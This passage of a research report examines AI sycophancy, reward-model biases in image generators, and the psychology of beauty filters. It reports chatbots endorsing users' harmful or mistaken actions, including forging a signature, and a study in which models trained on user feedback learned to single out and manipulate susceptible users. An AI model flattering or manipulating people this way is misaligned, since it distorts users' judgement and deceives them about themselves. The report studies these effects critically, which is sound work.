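OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up data. The episode therefore supports the theory but does not show how much each change contributed. OpenAI also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

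Thumbs-up data may carry more risk than the choices of paid raters because the person rating a compliment is also the one who received it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the request and judges the answer, since people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that agree with it.

In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative tactics that earned good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users could easily hide this manipulation. However, real people may be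 harder to read than simulated ones.

### What users reward, and what it does to them

The fullest study of real users' reactions, by Cheng and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. According to their preprint, the models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the tests ran from March to August 2025, so the newest chatbots may behave differently.

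The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average across three sets of requests. The first set was general questions about personal advice, where people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second was posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, limited to cases where the community decided they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these. The third set described harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, because people's rate in the Reddit set was zero by design and one can't calculate a percentage increase from zero.

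In one of the Reddit cases, quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was wrong. The top human reply was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that it was not wrong and added, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable."

For the advice questions and the harmful actions, the percentages count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. This excluded most replies; a typical model had 885 usable answers to 3,027 advice questions. Cheng and colleagues tried other ways of counting and still found that models endorsed actions much more often than people did, but the exact figure depends on the counting method.

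The 2,405 people mentioned in the first section, all in the United States, took part in three preregistered experiments, meaning that Cheng and colleagues had published their plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit community had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. The first also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like. The second varied whether participants believed that it came from a person or an AI. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one:

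| | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that an AI had written the reply changed the effect on people's judgement. The effect was stronger for people who thought the adviser was objective, and many described the flattering model as "fair" or "honest".

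Participants also rated the flattering replies higher, as the first section described. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the flattering model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Training a model on these participants' ratings would have made it more likely to give the replies that made them less willing to apologise.

The live chat was the most realistic of the experiments and had the smallest effects on judgement. It measured intentions straight after a single conversation, so it can't show whether anyone later made up with a friend. The effect of long use could be larger. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researcher Dana Calacci says that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model. The experiments didn't include a neutral reply, so the ratings can't show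 how much people prefer flattery to a neutral reply, which is the comparison that would matter most for training.

### The same loop for pictures

Developers of image generators also use reward models, which score a picture for its general quality or its fit to the request. Developers use the scores to filter images, compare generators and train them. If raters tend to choose pictures of attractive people, the models can give such pictures higher scores even when nobody asked for attractiveness.

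*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) edited facial attributes in photographs and recorded how reward models' scores changed. In two widely used models, PickScore and HPSv3, attractiveness was more strongly linked to higher scores than any other attribute. Youth and an oval face also raised scores in both, and chubby faces lowered them in HPSv3. The bias persisted with different captions. It resembled the bias of individual human raters, which suggests that the models learned it from people's choices. Some edits may have produced cleaner pictures than others, which could account for part of the result.

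A third reward model, ImageReward, was less affected. Its raters' instructions put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic preference, so what developers ask raters may matter a good deal.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) examined the effects of optimising generated images for higher scores. Optimising for PickScore produced the largest increase in exposed skin and in images that a classifier labelled as sexual. Optimising for ImageReward or HPS, a model from the same family as HPSv3, made pictures of varied people converge on White subjects. Optimising for what raters like can therefore change people's apparent race as well as how attractive they look.

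The ratings can come from a narrow group. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) traced the origins of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores an image's beauty from 1 to 10. Its training data came from three collections of rated images. One averaged 210 ratings per image, but the others averaged fewer than two, so a typical score in them was one person's opinion. The founder of LAION, the organisation behind the predictor, chose its design partly based on which version's results he liked best.

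Training an image generator on a biased reward model's scores probably makes its portraits of particular users more flattering, but none of these studies measures that effect. Measuring it would require generating portraits of real people before and after the training, and having independent raters compare both sets with unedited photographs.

Beauty filters could become flattering without a reward model. If an app promotes the filters people use most, and people use the ones that make them look better, then ranking by popularity favors flattering filters, just as a reward score would. This is inferred from how such rankings work. The reward-model studies do not test it, and people also choose filters because they are funny or new.

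### The case for some sycophancy

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes work by Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who doubt that sycophancy is always bad for users. They distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which consists of flattery, reassurance and a pleasing tone.

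They argue that some users trust an AI too much, while others ignore it even when it is right. A new employee who lacks confidence might take good advice more readily if it came with encouragement, whereas an experienced manager might trust a blunt answer more. If so, the best amount of verbal sycophancy would differ between users, and removing all of it would leave some worse off. The group is testing this with randomised experiments that vary both kinds of sycophancy and measure the quality of people's decisions, but it has not yet reported results.

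The idea is plausible for tone. A kind reply with an accurate grade isn't flattery in the sense used here, and Cheng and colleagues' results aren't evidence against such replies, since they varied the verdict itself. The idea is less plausible for compliments that overstate someone's ability. These may make the new employee more willing to follow the advice, but may also leave them with a mistaken impression of how good their work is. A study that measured only the immediate decision would miss that mistaken impression.

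## How beauty filters and image generators alter a face

Most live beauty filters make a selfie look better by moving and recolouring parts of it. Image generators, and some newer filters, produce an entirely new picture based on the selfie, so they can change things the user never mentioned.

### The steps of a live filter

Social media companies keep the code of their filters closed, so outsiders know the usual design better than the details of any one product. Riccio, Psomas and colleagues (2022), in *OpenFilter*, describe a first stage that finds the face and its features and a second that changes them. A typical filter repeats these steps for every frame of the video:

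1. A small neural network finds the face in the frame.
2. A second network estimates the positions of landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the chin. MediaPipe, the face-tracking software that Ilyosbekov (2026) used in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, places 478 of them. It finds no face in a full profile view.
3. The software joins the landmarks into a mesh of small triangles that covers the face like a net.
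4. It moves some corners of the mesh and stretches the picture inside each triangle to fit.
5. It smooths the skin.
6. It adds make-up.

The fourth step, warping, changes the shape of the face. Suppose a point on the jaw lies 70 pixels from the midline and the filter moves it to 65. The pixels around it have to move too. Any pixel p inside a triangle with corners A, B and C is a weighted average of those corners:

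p = aA + bB + cC, where a + b + c = 1

When the corners move to A′, B′ and C′, the software keeps the same weights and puts the pixel at aA′ + bB′ + cC′. A pixel beside the jaw point moves nearly five pixels, while one beside a fixed corner hardly moves, so the skin stretches without tearing. The filter slims a nose by moving the points on its sides inwards, and enlarges an eye by moving the surrounding points away from the eye's centre.

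Smoothing replaces each skin pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours of a similar colour. A pore or a faint line differs little from the skin around it, so it fades into the average. The edge of a nostril differs a lot, so it stays sharp. Make-up is a simple blend:

new colour = (1 − w) × old colour + w × make-up colour

With w = 0.3, the lips take 30% of their colour from the lipstick and keep most of their own texture.

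Thousands of beauty filters exist, but Riccio and colleagues note that they make similar changes, giving the face smooth, evenly coloured skin, almond-shaped eyes, full lips, a small nose and prominent cheekbones.

Every step after the second depends on the landmarks. When a hand crosses the face, the software must estimate where the hidden points are, so lipstick may appear on the fingers or the make-up may jump around. Warping the image to slim a jaw can also bend a door frame behind it. These glitches are a nuisance, but they remind users that a filter is on.

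### Bold Glamour

TikTok's Bold Glamour filter, released in early 2023, has fewer of these glitches. It stays fixed when a hand crosses the face, according to *How beauty filters like TikTok's 'bold glamour' affect tweens using social media* (Pescott, 2023). TikTok has not said how the filter works. *Researchers have decoded TikTok's viral Bold Glamour filter* (Petrova, 2025) reports that experts suspect it uses a generative adversarial network (GAN).

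A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, G, takes a photo x and produces an altered one, G(x). The discriminator, D, sees both altered photos and real examples of the desired look, y, and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts D to make the following quantity large and G to make it small:

average of log D(y) + average of log(1 − D(G(x)))

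The discriminator is trained to score real examples near 1 and generated ones near 0, while the generator is trained to produce faces that the discriminator scores as real. Developers usually add a penalty for changing the original photo too much, because otherwise the generator could return the same flawless face for everybody.

Petrova says the suspected method compares the user's face with a vast database of other images. But an ordinary GAN uses those images only during training. Afterwards, the app needs only the generator, which turns each frame into a new one.

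This probably explains why the effect stays in place when a hand passes in front of the face. A mesh filter attaches its changes to estimated points on the face, even when those points are covered. A trained generator computes each new pixel from the pixels around it. If its training included partly covered faces, it can learn to leave a finger alone and retouch the cheek beside it. But a mesh filter with a separate hand detector could do something similar, so the stability doesn't prove that Bold Glamour is a GAN.

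According to Petrova, John Toms and colleagues photographed ten women with a smartphone, with and without the filter, and measured the changes using software that maps nearly a thousand points on a face. They judged changes to skin and make-up by eye.

- The upper lip grew taller by 25% on average and the lower lip by 16%.
- The tip and base of the nose became narrower, and the tip turned upwards.
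- The jaw became wider and the forehead taller. Many of these structural changes were under 10%.
- The cheekbones became more defined, and the right eyebrow rose slightly.
- Wrinkles, smile lines, hollows under the eyes and dark patches faded, while the eyebrows became thicker and darker.

The wider jaw is surprising because beauty filters have a reputation for slimming faces. Toms and colleagues suggest that the filter mixes feminine features, such as raised eyebrows, with masculine ones, such as a strong jaw, to appeal to more people. A sample of ten women can't show how the filter treats men, and is too small to show how it treats different ethnic groups. In *What TikTok Claims, what Bold Glamour Does*, Doh, Canali and Oliver (2025) compared the filter's effects across demographic groups and concluded that it pushes faces towards European standards of beauty, despite TikTok's claims of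 inclusivity.

### How strangers rate filtered faces

These measurements don't show how much better a filtered face looks to other people. The best evidence on that comes from *What is Beautiful is Still Good*, the 2024 study by Aditya Gulati and colleagues discussed in the first section. They applied a popular beauty filter to photos of 462 people and recruited 2,748 raters. Each rater scored ten photos on seven-point scales and never saw the same person both with and without the filter. The researchers didn't tell the raters that half the photos were filtered.

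The median gain in attractiveness was one point, and no face scored lower after filtering. The average score rose from 3.57 to 5.01, and the share of faces scoring 5 or more rose from about 17% to about 75%. Women gained slightly more than men (1.53 points versus 1.34), and middle-aged people gained more than young people (1.57 versus 1.18).

The most attractive faces gained least, partly because their scores had less room to rise. Chance probably contributed too, since a face that happened to draw harsh raters for its unfiltered photo would tend to score higher in the filtered one even if the filter did nothing. This effect should be small because each photo received at least 25 ratings.

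The filter also raised scores for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness. This is the attractiveness halo effect, the tendency to credit good-looking people with other good qualities. Both male and female raters rated the women as more attractive but less intelligent than the men, and the filter widened both gaps.

The paper also reports that male raters judged women less intelligent after filtering than before. This claim is less secure because the analysis by gender put the ratings of filtered and unfiltered photos on separately estimated scales, which the paper warns against comparing directly. The finding that women fell further behind men doesn't depend on such a comparison.

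Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters might weaken the halo effect. Differences in attractiveness accounted for 33% of the differences in perceived intelligence between faces before filtering, and 4% after. Beyond a certain level, extra attractiveness seems to add little to how clever someone looks. However, this levelling would require nearly everyone to use a filter, because if only some people do, they gain an advantage over those who don't.

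### Whether filters make faces more alike

Critics often say that filters give everyone the same face. To test this, Riccio and colleagues built OpenFilter, a tool that feeds existing photos to Instagram through a virtual webcam so the app treats each one as a live selfie. They applied eight popular beauty filters to a diverse collection of 108,501 faces and called the result FairBeauty.

The researchers then measured how much the two faces in a pair differed. A face-recognition model turns a photo into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar faces have similar embeddings. The distance between two embeddings is a rough measure of how different the faces look to the model. The researchers used six models, with 500 pairs of faces for each. With all six, the filtered faces were closer together on average than the originals, by far more than chance would explain. The two faces in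 a pair often had different filters, so the result doesn't depend on giving both the same one.

Riccio and colleagues also blurred and pixelated the original photos, which brought the faces closer together by a similar amount. Blurring removes detail that a model could use to tell people apart, without making their features more alike, and skin smoothing removes detail too. The experiment therefore supports the claim that filters make faces more alike, but it can't show how much of the change comes from similar noses and lips and how much from lost skin texture.

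Filtered people also remain easy to recognise. In a second test, three face-recognition systems judged whether two photos showed the same person. They were right about 99.8% of the time with unfiltered photos and 99.4 to 99.6% with a mixture of filters. The most disruptive filter, which also strongly changed contrast and colour, reduced accuracy to about 96%. A flattering selfie is usually still recognisable as the user, which makes it easier to accept as a true picture.

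### Changes nobody asked for

People who use beauty filters expect their faces to change, but an image generator can alter a face even when asked for something else. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo* (2026), the journalist Mischa Anouk Smith describes asking an AI tool for a dog and finding that it had also changed her face. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that an AI edit of a workplace photo smoothed away the signs of Rhiannon Morgan's rare skin condition. It also reports that BBC Wales tested several AI tools that removed visible differences from photos.

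The way these tools work makes such changes likely. Many image generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise that developers have added to pictures. To edit a photo, the model typically starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the photo and the written request, so it redraws the woman's face even if she asked only for a dog. Areas she didn't ask to change may change too, unless the developer adds a step that copies them back from the original photo.

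Small details are the most likely to be lost. Many models work on a compressed version of the photo, which can lose freckles, scars and fine lines. The model then fills the gaps with what was common in its training pictures, and many published portraits are already retouched. Reward models that favour attractive faces, described in the previous section, may also contribute to the loss of these details. These causes are plausible, but companies publish too little about their training to show how much each contributes.

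The wording of a request may also lead an image generator to produce a better-looking face. In *Lookism*, Gulati, Lepri and Oliver (2024) present four portraits from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 as examples of a generator linking looks with ability. They asked for portraits of an intelligent person, an unintelligent one, a very competent one and a very incompetent one. Four pictures are weak evidence, but if the link is common, asking for a more professional headshot could change the face as well as the clothes.

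Ilyosbekov tested five commercial editors in November 2026. He asked them to edit 15 computer-generated portraits, changing either the nose or the jaw and neck, as a facelift would. The main failure he saw was "generic beautification": smoother skin, brighter teeth and slightly larger eyes. He therefore told the editor in every request to avoid a "beauty filter, skin smoothing, airbrushing, wrinkle removal". In the facelift examples he shows, the editor still made changes outside the requested area, smoothing wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes.

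He measured the colour change in the requested area and in the upper face, which the editor should have left alone. He then calculated a localisation ratio:

localisation = requested change ÷ (requested change + unrequested change)

A ratio of 1 means that the protected area didn't change, and 0.5 means that it changed as much as the requested one. These are the median results for the jaw and neck, with a likeness score from a face-recognition model on which 1 means a perfect match:

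| Editor | Likeness | Change in jaw and neck | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst (OpenAI) | 0.81 | 6.8 | 0.62 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare (OpenAI) | 0.80 | 6.3 | 0.61 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 0.84 | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 (Google) | 0.87 | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| FLUX 3 (Black Forest Labs) | 0.96 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

FLUX 3 looks best on likeness and localisation only because it mostly returned the photo unchanged. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) gives the general rule that a test has to score likeness together with whether the editor made the requested change, since an untouched photo preserves the person perfectly.

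The other four editors clearly changed parts of the face they should have left alone. But a facelift request may suggest that the user wants to look younger, so these unintended changes could be smaller for a request about a dog. The portraits were also synthetic, and a colour change doesn't show whether a face became more attractive.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) reports a much larger test, with real faces and more ordinary requests. The researchers gave six editors celebrity photos and sequences of four instructions about hair, hats, glasses or head direction, and evaluated about a million images. The editors made an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. They often changed hair colour when asked only for a new hairstyle. They made more unrequested changes to men than to women, especially dark-skinned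 men, and more to older people than to younger ones. Several editors also preserved the likeness of young faces better.

This count covered hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, but not make-up or the shape of the nose and jaw, so it doesn't measure beautification. An editor could have smoothed every face without adding to the count. The true number of unrequested changes is therefore probably higher than 25.

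Image editors can also change skin colour. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) took 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age, and asked three openly available editors to show each person in 20 roles or situations, such as a doctor or a wheelchair user. No request mentioned skin. Two AI models judged that 62 to 71% of the 5,040 results, depending on the editor, had lighter skin than the original. The share was 72 to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people.

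The AI judges seem to have overestimated the shift. Seo and colleagues had people rate 500 of the same images on a five-point scale, where 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin. People's average ratings for the three editors were 3.18 to 3.22, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 from the AI models. The shift people saw was about a third as large, though it also differed by race. Some of it may come from brighter lighting, since a doctor's portrait often has a bright background.

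Lightening the skin in a portrait makes it less accurate, but flatters the subject only by a standard that prefers light skin. In Gulati and colleagues' filter study, attractiveness ratings did not differ significantly by ethnicity before or after filtering. An editor that lightens a Black woman's skin may therefore move her portrait towards a beauty standard that many viewers don't hold.

These tests show that current image editors often change a person's appearance without being asked. They are much weaker evidence of how flattering the changes are, because none of them had people rate attractiveness before and after the edit. AI ratings would be a poor substitute, because in preliminary experiments by Gulati and colleagues, models that can read images tended to give everyone extremely high attractiveness scores.

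### Whether people notice

A viewer who knows that a picture is altered can discount it. To find out how often people can tell, Conwill, Anthony and Scheirer, in *Has the Virtualization of the Face Changed Facial Perception?*, showed 479 people a mixture of original and edited portraits and asked whether each looked digitally altered. These are the shares of "yes" answers, calculated from their published counts:

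| Picture | Judged altered |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 39% |
| Wider eyes | 39% |
| Smaller nose | 40% |
| Slimmer face | 41% |
| Smoother skin | 42% |
| "Glamorous" retouching | 48% |
| Added objects or masks, such as sunglasses or a pumpkin | 62% |

People were no more likely to suspect a face with widened eyes than an untouched one. But they also missed the pumpkin, an obvious fake, 38% of the time, which suggests that many of these online participants weren't paying attention. Careful viewers might do better. Even so, most of the retouched faces scored close to the unedited ones and far from the obvious fakes.

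Flores Bravo and Ramenzoni (2025), in *Perceptions of A.I.-Enhanced Bodies*, found a similar divide with pictures of bodies when they asked 24 young adults in a supervised experiment to spot AI-enhanced images. Women correctly classified 91% of the AI-enhanced pictures of women, but only 41% of those edited with an ordinary retouching app and 50% of the unaltered ones. The AI images were easy to spot because their features were exaggerated. The result reflects the size of the edit more than the use of AI, and a subtler AI edit could be as hard to spot as the app's. Neither experiment tested Bold Glamour or faces from the newest image editors.

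The evidence is mixed on how well people notice changes to their own face. In the study by Felisberti and Musholt (2014), mentioned in the first section, people struggled to pick out their unedited photo. About half of the participants preferred their face with a smaller nose, and about a quarter preferred larger eyes. But in a later study of 40 Snapchat filter users, people thought they looked significantly different with a filter on, even when the change was small.

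These findings may be compatible. Someone who compares two versions of their face can see that they differ without knowing which one is accurate. In Epley and Whitchurch's line-ups, described in the second section, people looking for their real photo tended to pick one blended with a more attractive face. A small edit that makes a face more attractive is probably the hardest kind for people to notice in their own photos.

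## What seeing one's own beautified face does

A user who switches off a beauty filter sees a less attractive face than the one on screen a moment earlier. Strangers' ratings in *What is Beautiful is Still Good* suggest the difference can be large. Some psychologists expect this to leave users unhappy with their real face, while others expect it to make them more confident. Both views have some experimental support.

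### Two predictions

Those who expect harm usually start from self-discrepancy theory, which the psychologist E. Tory Higgins published in 1987. It distinguishes the actual self (the attributes people believe they have) from the ideal self (the attributes they would like to have). A self-discrepancy is the gap between the two. For looks, it is a subtraction:

gap = ideal attractiveness − actual attractiveness

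Both terms are the person's own ratings, so the gap can change while the face stays the same. Higgins argued that people feel more disappointed and dissatisfied as the gap grows. Applied to filters, the theory suggests this sequence:

1. A woman sees a more attractive version of her own face.
2. She starts to treat that version as the way she would like to look.
3. The gap between her ideal and her real face widens.
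4. She turns the filter off and likes her real face less than before.

Suppose a woman rates her looks at 4 out of 7 and would like to be a 5.5, a gap of 1.5. The gap grows to 2 if a beauty filter raises her ideal to 6, or if it lowers her rating of her real face to 3.5. The gap shrinks to 1 if she comes to rate herself a 4.5, or decides that a 5 would be good enough. An experiment that measures only the gap can't show whether her ideal or her rating of herself changed.

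A person's own filtered face may be a more powerful standard than a celebrity's because it seems attainable. Abigail, a 21-year-old quoted by HomeWord, said of editing her selfies, "You look at that idealized version of yourself and you just want it."

Andrada compares filters to distorted mirrors and suggests that seeing the filtered face may change how people feel when they look at the unfiltered one. Repeated exposure may also make the filtered face look normal. This could affect even people who don't want the filtered face, because ordinary skin will look flawed if smooth skin comes to look normal. The argument is philosophical, and the experiments described here can't test it because they expose people to a filter only briefly.

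The argument that seeing one's own beautified face raises confidence draws on research into how people compare themselves with others. Seeing someone more attractive can produce a contrast effect, in which people rate themselves lower, or an assimilation effect, in which they feel similar to that person and rate themselves higher. Niu (2021), in *Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive*, argues that a filtered selfie should produce assimilation because the changes are subtle and automatic, so users can't easily distinguish them from their real face, and because users would rather believe they could look like the picture than dwell on the difference.

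### The slimming-filter experiment

Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz ran the best-known experiment on the first prediction. They tested whether comparing one's real appearance with a digitally altered version of oneself, which they called social self-comparison, does more harm than comparing oneself with other people. *Social self-comparison* (Dolan, 2025) and *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025) describe the study.

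The participants were 187 American social media users aged 19 to 66, with an average age of 36. Of these, 156 were women and 153 were white. They answered questions about their body image and social media use, then used or watched filters from an app called Snow. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three tasks:

- 63 people applied a slimming filter to their own image;
- 79 people watched a video of someone else using that filter;
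- 45 people applied a filter to their own image that only tinted it blue.

The blue filter is a good control because looking at oneself on a screen can be unpleasant even without any beautification.

Participants then answered questionnaires, including one on body dysmorphic thoughts, meaning a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. For example, they reported whether they thought having their ideal looks would make them much happier. People who had used the slimming filter on themselves had more of these thoughts than the other groups. They also had a stronger wish to lose weight and a larger gap between their current and ideal body size. They ranked appearance as more central to who they were, showed more prejudice against fat people, and more strongly preferred their filtered image to their real appearance. Watching someone else use the filter had some of the same effects, but weaker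 ones.

Reynolds reports that anti-fat attitudes were 11% stronger among filter users. Neither account gives the size of the other effects, so they could be statistically reliable but small. Schroeder told Dolan that slimming filters "can trigger body dysmorphia", but a few questionnaire answers after one session measure passing thoughts rather than a disorder.

The researchers also used mediation analysis to test which psychological steps might link the filter to the outcomes. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026), a systematic review of research on altered images of oneself, reports that comparing oneself with the image helped account for the effects on the wish to lose weight, the focus on appearance and anti-fat attitudes. It did not account for the gap between people's current and ideal body, or for their preference for the filtered image. Body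 dysmorphic thoughts helped account for all the outcomes, mainly when the researchers compared the slimming filter with the blue one.

This gives self-discrepancy theory only partial support, because the comparison didn't explain the wider gap the theory predicts it should produce. The order of the steps is also uncertain. Participants were randomly assigned the slimming filter, but whether they then compared themselves with their filtered image or had dysmorphic thoughts was not random. Someone who already wanted to lose weight might have compared themselves more for that reason.

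A difference in the questions also weakens the evidence. People who used a filter on themselves answered questions about comparing themselves with their own altered image, while those who watched the video answered questions about comparing themselves with another person. The finding that self-comparison was stronger therefore rests on answers to different questions.

The groups were also uneven in size. If each person had an equal chance of joining each group and nobody left, groups at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The researchers may have planned unequal groups, but they also excluded people who used filters other than the assigned one. Perhaps some people assigned the dull blue filter switched to a prettier one because they cared especially about their looks. Excluding them would have left a control group that was less concerned about appearance than usual, making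 the slimming filter look more harmful than it was.

### An experiment in which the filter helped

Niu tested the more optimistic prediction on 150 first-year women at a university in central China, whose average age was 19. Niu randomly assigned them to see themselves on an iPad through either a beauty filter or the ordinary front camera. The filter evened out their skin, enlarged their eyes, slimmed their faces and added some make-up. The students believed they were testing the resolution and colour of a selfie app. They saw their faces during a supposed equipment check, then again for 15 seconds before answering the main questions.

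The filter made students more satisfied with their appearance and improved their mood. Adjusted for their earlier answers, the standardised coefficients were 0.17 for satisfaction and 0.21 for mood. With two groups of equal size, these correspond to differences of about 0.34 and 0.42 standard deviations, which are modest but noticeable.

According to *How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem*, harm is most likely when people see a large difference between their edited and real selves. Niu found the reverse among students who saw the filtered image. Those who thought the filter had improved their looks more were happier with their appearance and in a better mood. This part of the result is only a correlation, and students who liked the picture may have credited the filter with more improvement because they liked it.

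A less direct measure gave weak evidence that the filter damaged students' self-esteem without their noticing. Before and after the equipment check, students sorted words as fast as they could in a test that measures how readily people associate themselves with pleasant words. Scores fell in both groups, and fell further in the filter group. But the filter group had started with higher scores, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second test. Once Niu adjusted for the starting scores, the two groups did not differ significantly afterwards.

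Niu's result and Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's could both be right, because the studies measured different things. Niu asked how students felt about their appearance "right now" and dropped two questions about body size. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz asked about weight, ideal body size and the wish to look different. A woman can feel prettier after seeing a filtered selfie and also want to look more like it. The studies also differed in the filters they used and in the age and nationality of their participants.

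As the accounts describe them, neither experiment had participants look at their unfiltered face again before they answered. Both studies may therefore have missed the last step of the proposed mechanism, which is disappointment when the filter comes off. Niu's students might even have been rating the filtered face on the iPad. Both studies also measured feelings in the same session as the filter, so they can't show whether the good or bad feelings lasted beyond it.

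### Prior self-esteem

Whether a filtered image helps or hurts may depend on how people already feel about their looks. In *Augmented self*, Javornik, Marder and colleagues (2021) tested this in three laboratory experiments that compared an ordinary mirror with a screen showing a live image of the user's face with virtual make-up added. They measured the gap between ideal and actual attractiveness.

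The researchers expected the make-up mirror to help people with low appearance self-esteem and harm those with high appearance self-esteem. They reasoned that people unsure of their looks are more open to a new version of themselves, whereas people sure of their looks find the alteration unsettling. The overall results supported this, but the effects varied between experiments. In one, the gap between actual and ideal looks was larger among people with high appearance self-esteem after they used the mirror, mainly because they rated their actual looks lower. In another, the gap shrank among people with lower self-esteem because their ideal came down.

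The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the altered face becomes a more demanding standard. People who saw themselves with make-up had a lower ideal for their own attractiveness than people who saw themselves without it, perhaps because the make-up made their ideal look less impressive than they had imagined. Where the gap between the real face and the ideal did widen, it was mainly because people thought less of their real face, not because their ideal rose.

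This also complicates the common assumption that filters are most dangerous for insecure people, but the pattern may not be general. Niu found no sign that the filter's effect on students' satisfaction with their appearance depended on their earlier self-esteem or satisfaction with their looks. A make-up mirror in a shop also shows a look that someone can buy and put on, while a beauty filter may show one they can't, such as a narrower jaw. In the third make-up experiment, all 123 participants were women recruited from a British university, with an average age of 24.

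Interviews suggest that the same person's ideal and actual ratings can both change. Kumar and Agarwal interviewed 18 young filter users from the Delhi area, in a study covered by Soman and colleagues' review. Some said that filters had raised their standard of attractiveness, and that comparing themselves with others' filtered pictures had lowered their view of their own looks. Others felt inspired or more confident. Eighteen interviews can't show how common each reaction is, but they make it less likely that filters affect everyone the same way.

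### Whether only idealised pictures do harm

For a review published in October 2026, Soman and colleagues searched two databases for studies from 2021 to May 2026. They found 624 records, including 107 duplicates, and read 61 papers in full. Only eight met their criteria. None of the eight measured positive body image, which means appreciating and accepting one's body and is more than not being dissatisfied with it. A later experiment on beauty filters did measure body appreciation, but not as an outcome of seeing the filter.

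The review describes Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's study as its only randomised experiment. That description is too narrow, because the review also includes Javornik and colleagues' report of three experiments with make-up mirrors, and lists it alongside that study in its quality table. Still, few of the eight papers can show that an altered picture caused any effect.

The review's main claim is that harm is concentrated in idealising portrayals, which make the user better-looking, while faithful, playful or stylised portrayals have neutral or good effects. If this is right, designers could keep the technology and avoid most of the harm by dropping the beautification. The evidence comes from four kinds of study, each with a different weakness.

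The largest study is a survey of 536 British adults who had used an Instagram face filter in the previous month. In *What lies behind the filter?*, Javornik, Marder and colleagues (2021) asked them why they used filters and how they felt. The coefficients below, which Soman and colleagues report, show how each motive was related to well-being. A negative number means that people with a stronger motive scored lower on well-being.

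| Reason for using filters | Self-acceptance | Positive mood |
|---|---|---|
| To show an ideal self | −0.27 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| To show one's true self | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| To show a transformed self | +0.15 | +0.16 |

The survey measured people's motives, not what the filter did to their faces. Two people could use the same skin-smoothing filter, one to hide a blemish and the other to look like a film star. People who don't accept their looks may also be more likely to want an ideal version of themselves, in which case low self-acceptance would be the cause rather than the effect. The survey also can't show that idealising filters are worse than no filter, because everyone in it used filters.

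Reverse causation is a problem for the review's other surveys too. Garg and colleagues surveyed 780 users of AI beauty filters in India and found that heavier users had a worse body image, more fear of others judging their looks and lower appearance self-esteem. But a panel study, *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, reports associations in both directions over time.

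Caravelli and colleagues compared beautifying filters with playful, or "goofy", ones in a survey of 340 students at San Diego State University. In the review's table of results, each kind of filter taken separately was associated with more concern about body image and more dissatisfaction with one's face, although the review's text says that only the beautifying filters were associated with dissatisfaction. The association for playful filters disappeared only when the researchers entered both kinds in the same analysis, probably because people who use many playful filters also use many beautifying ones. This fits the claim that beautification is the problem, but it is a correlation among students at one university, most of them women.

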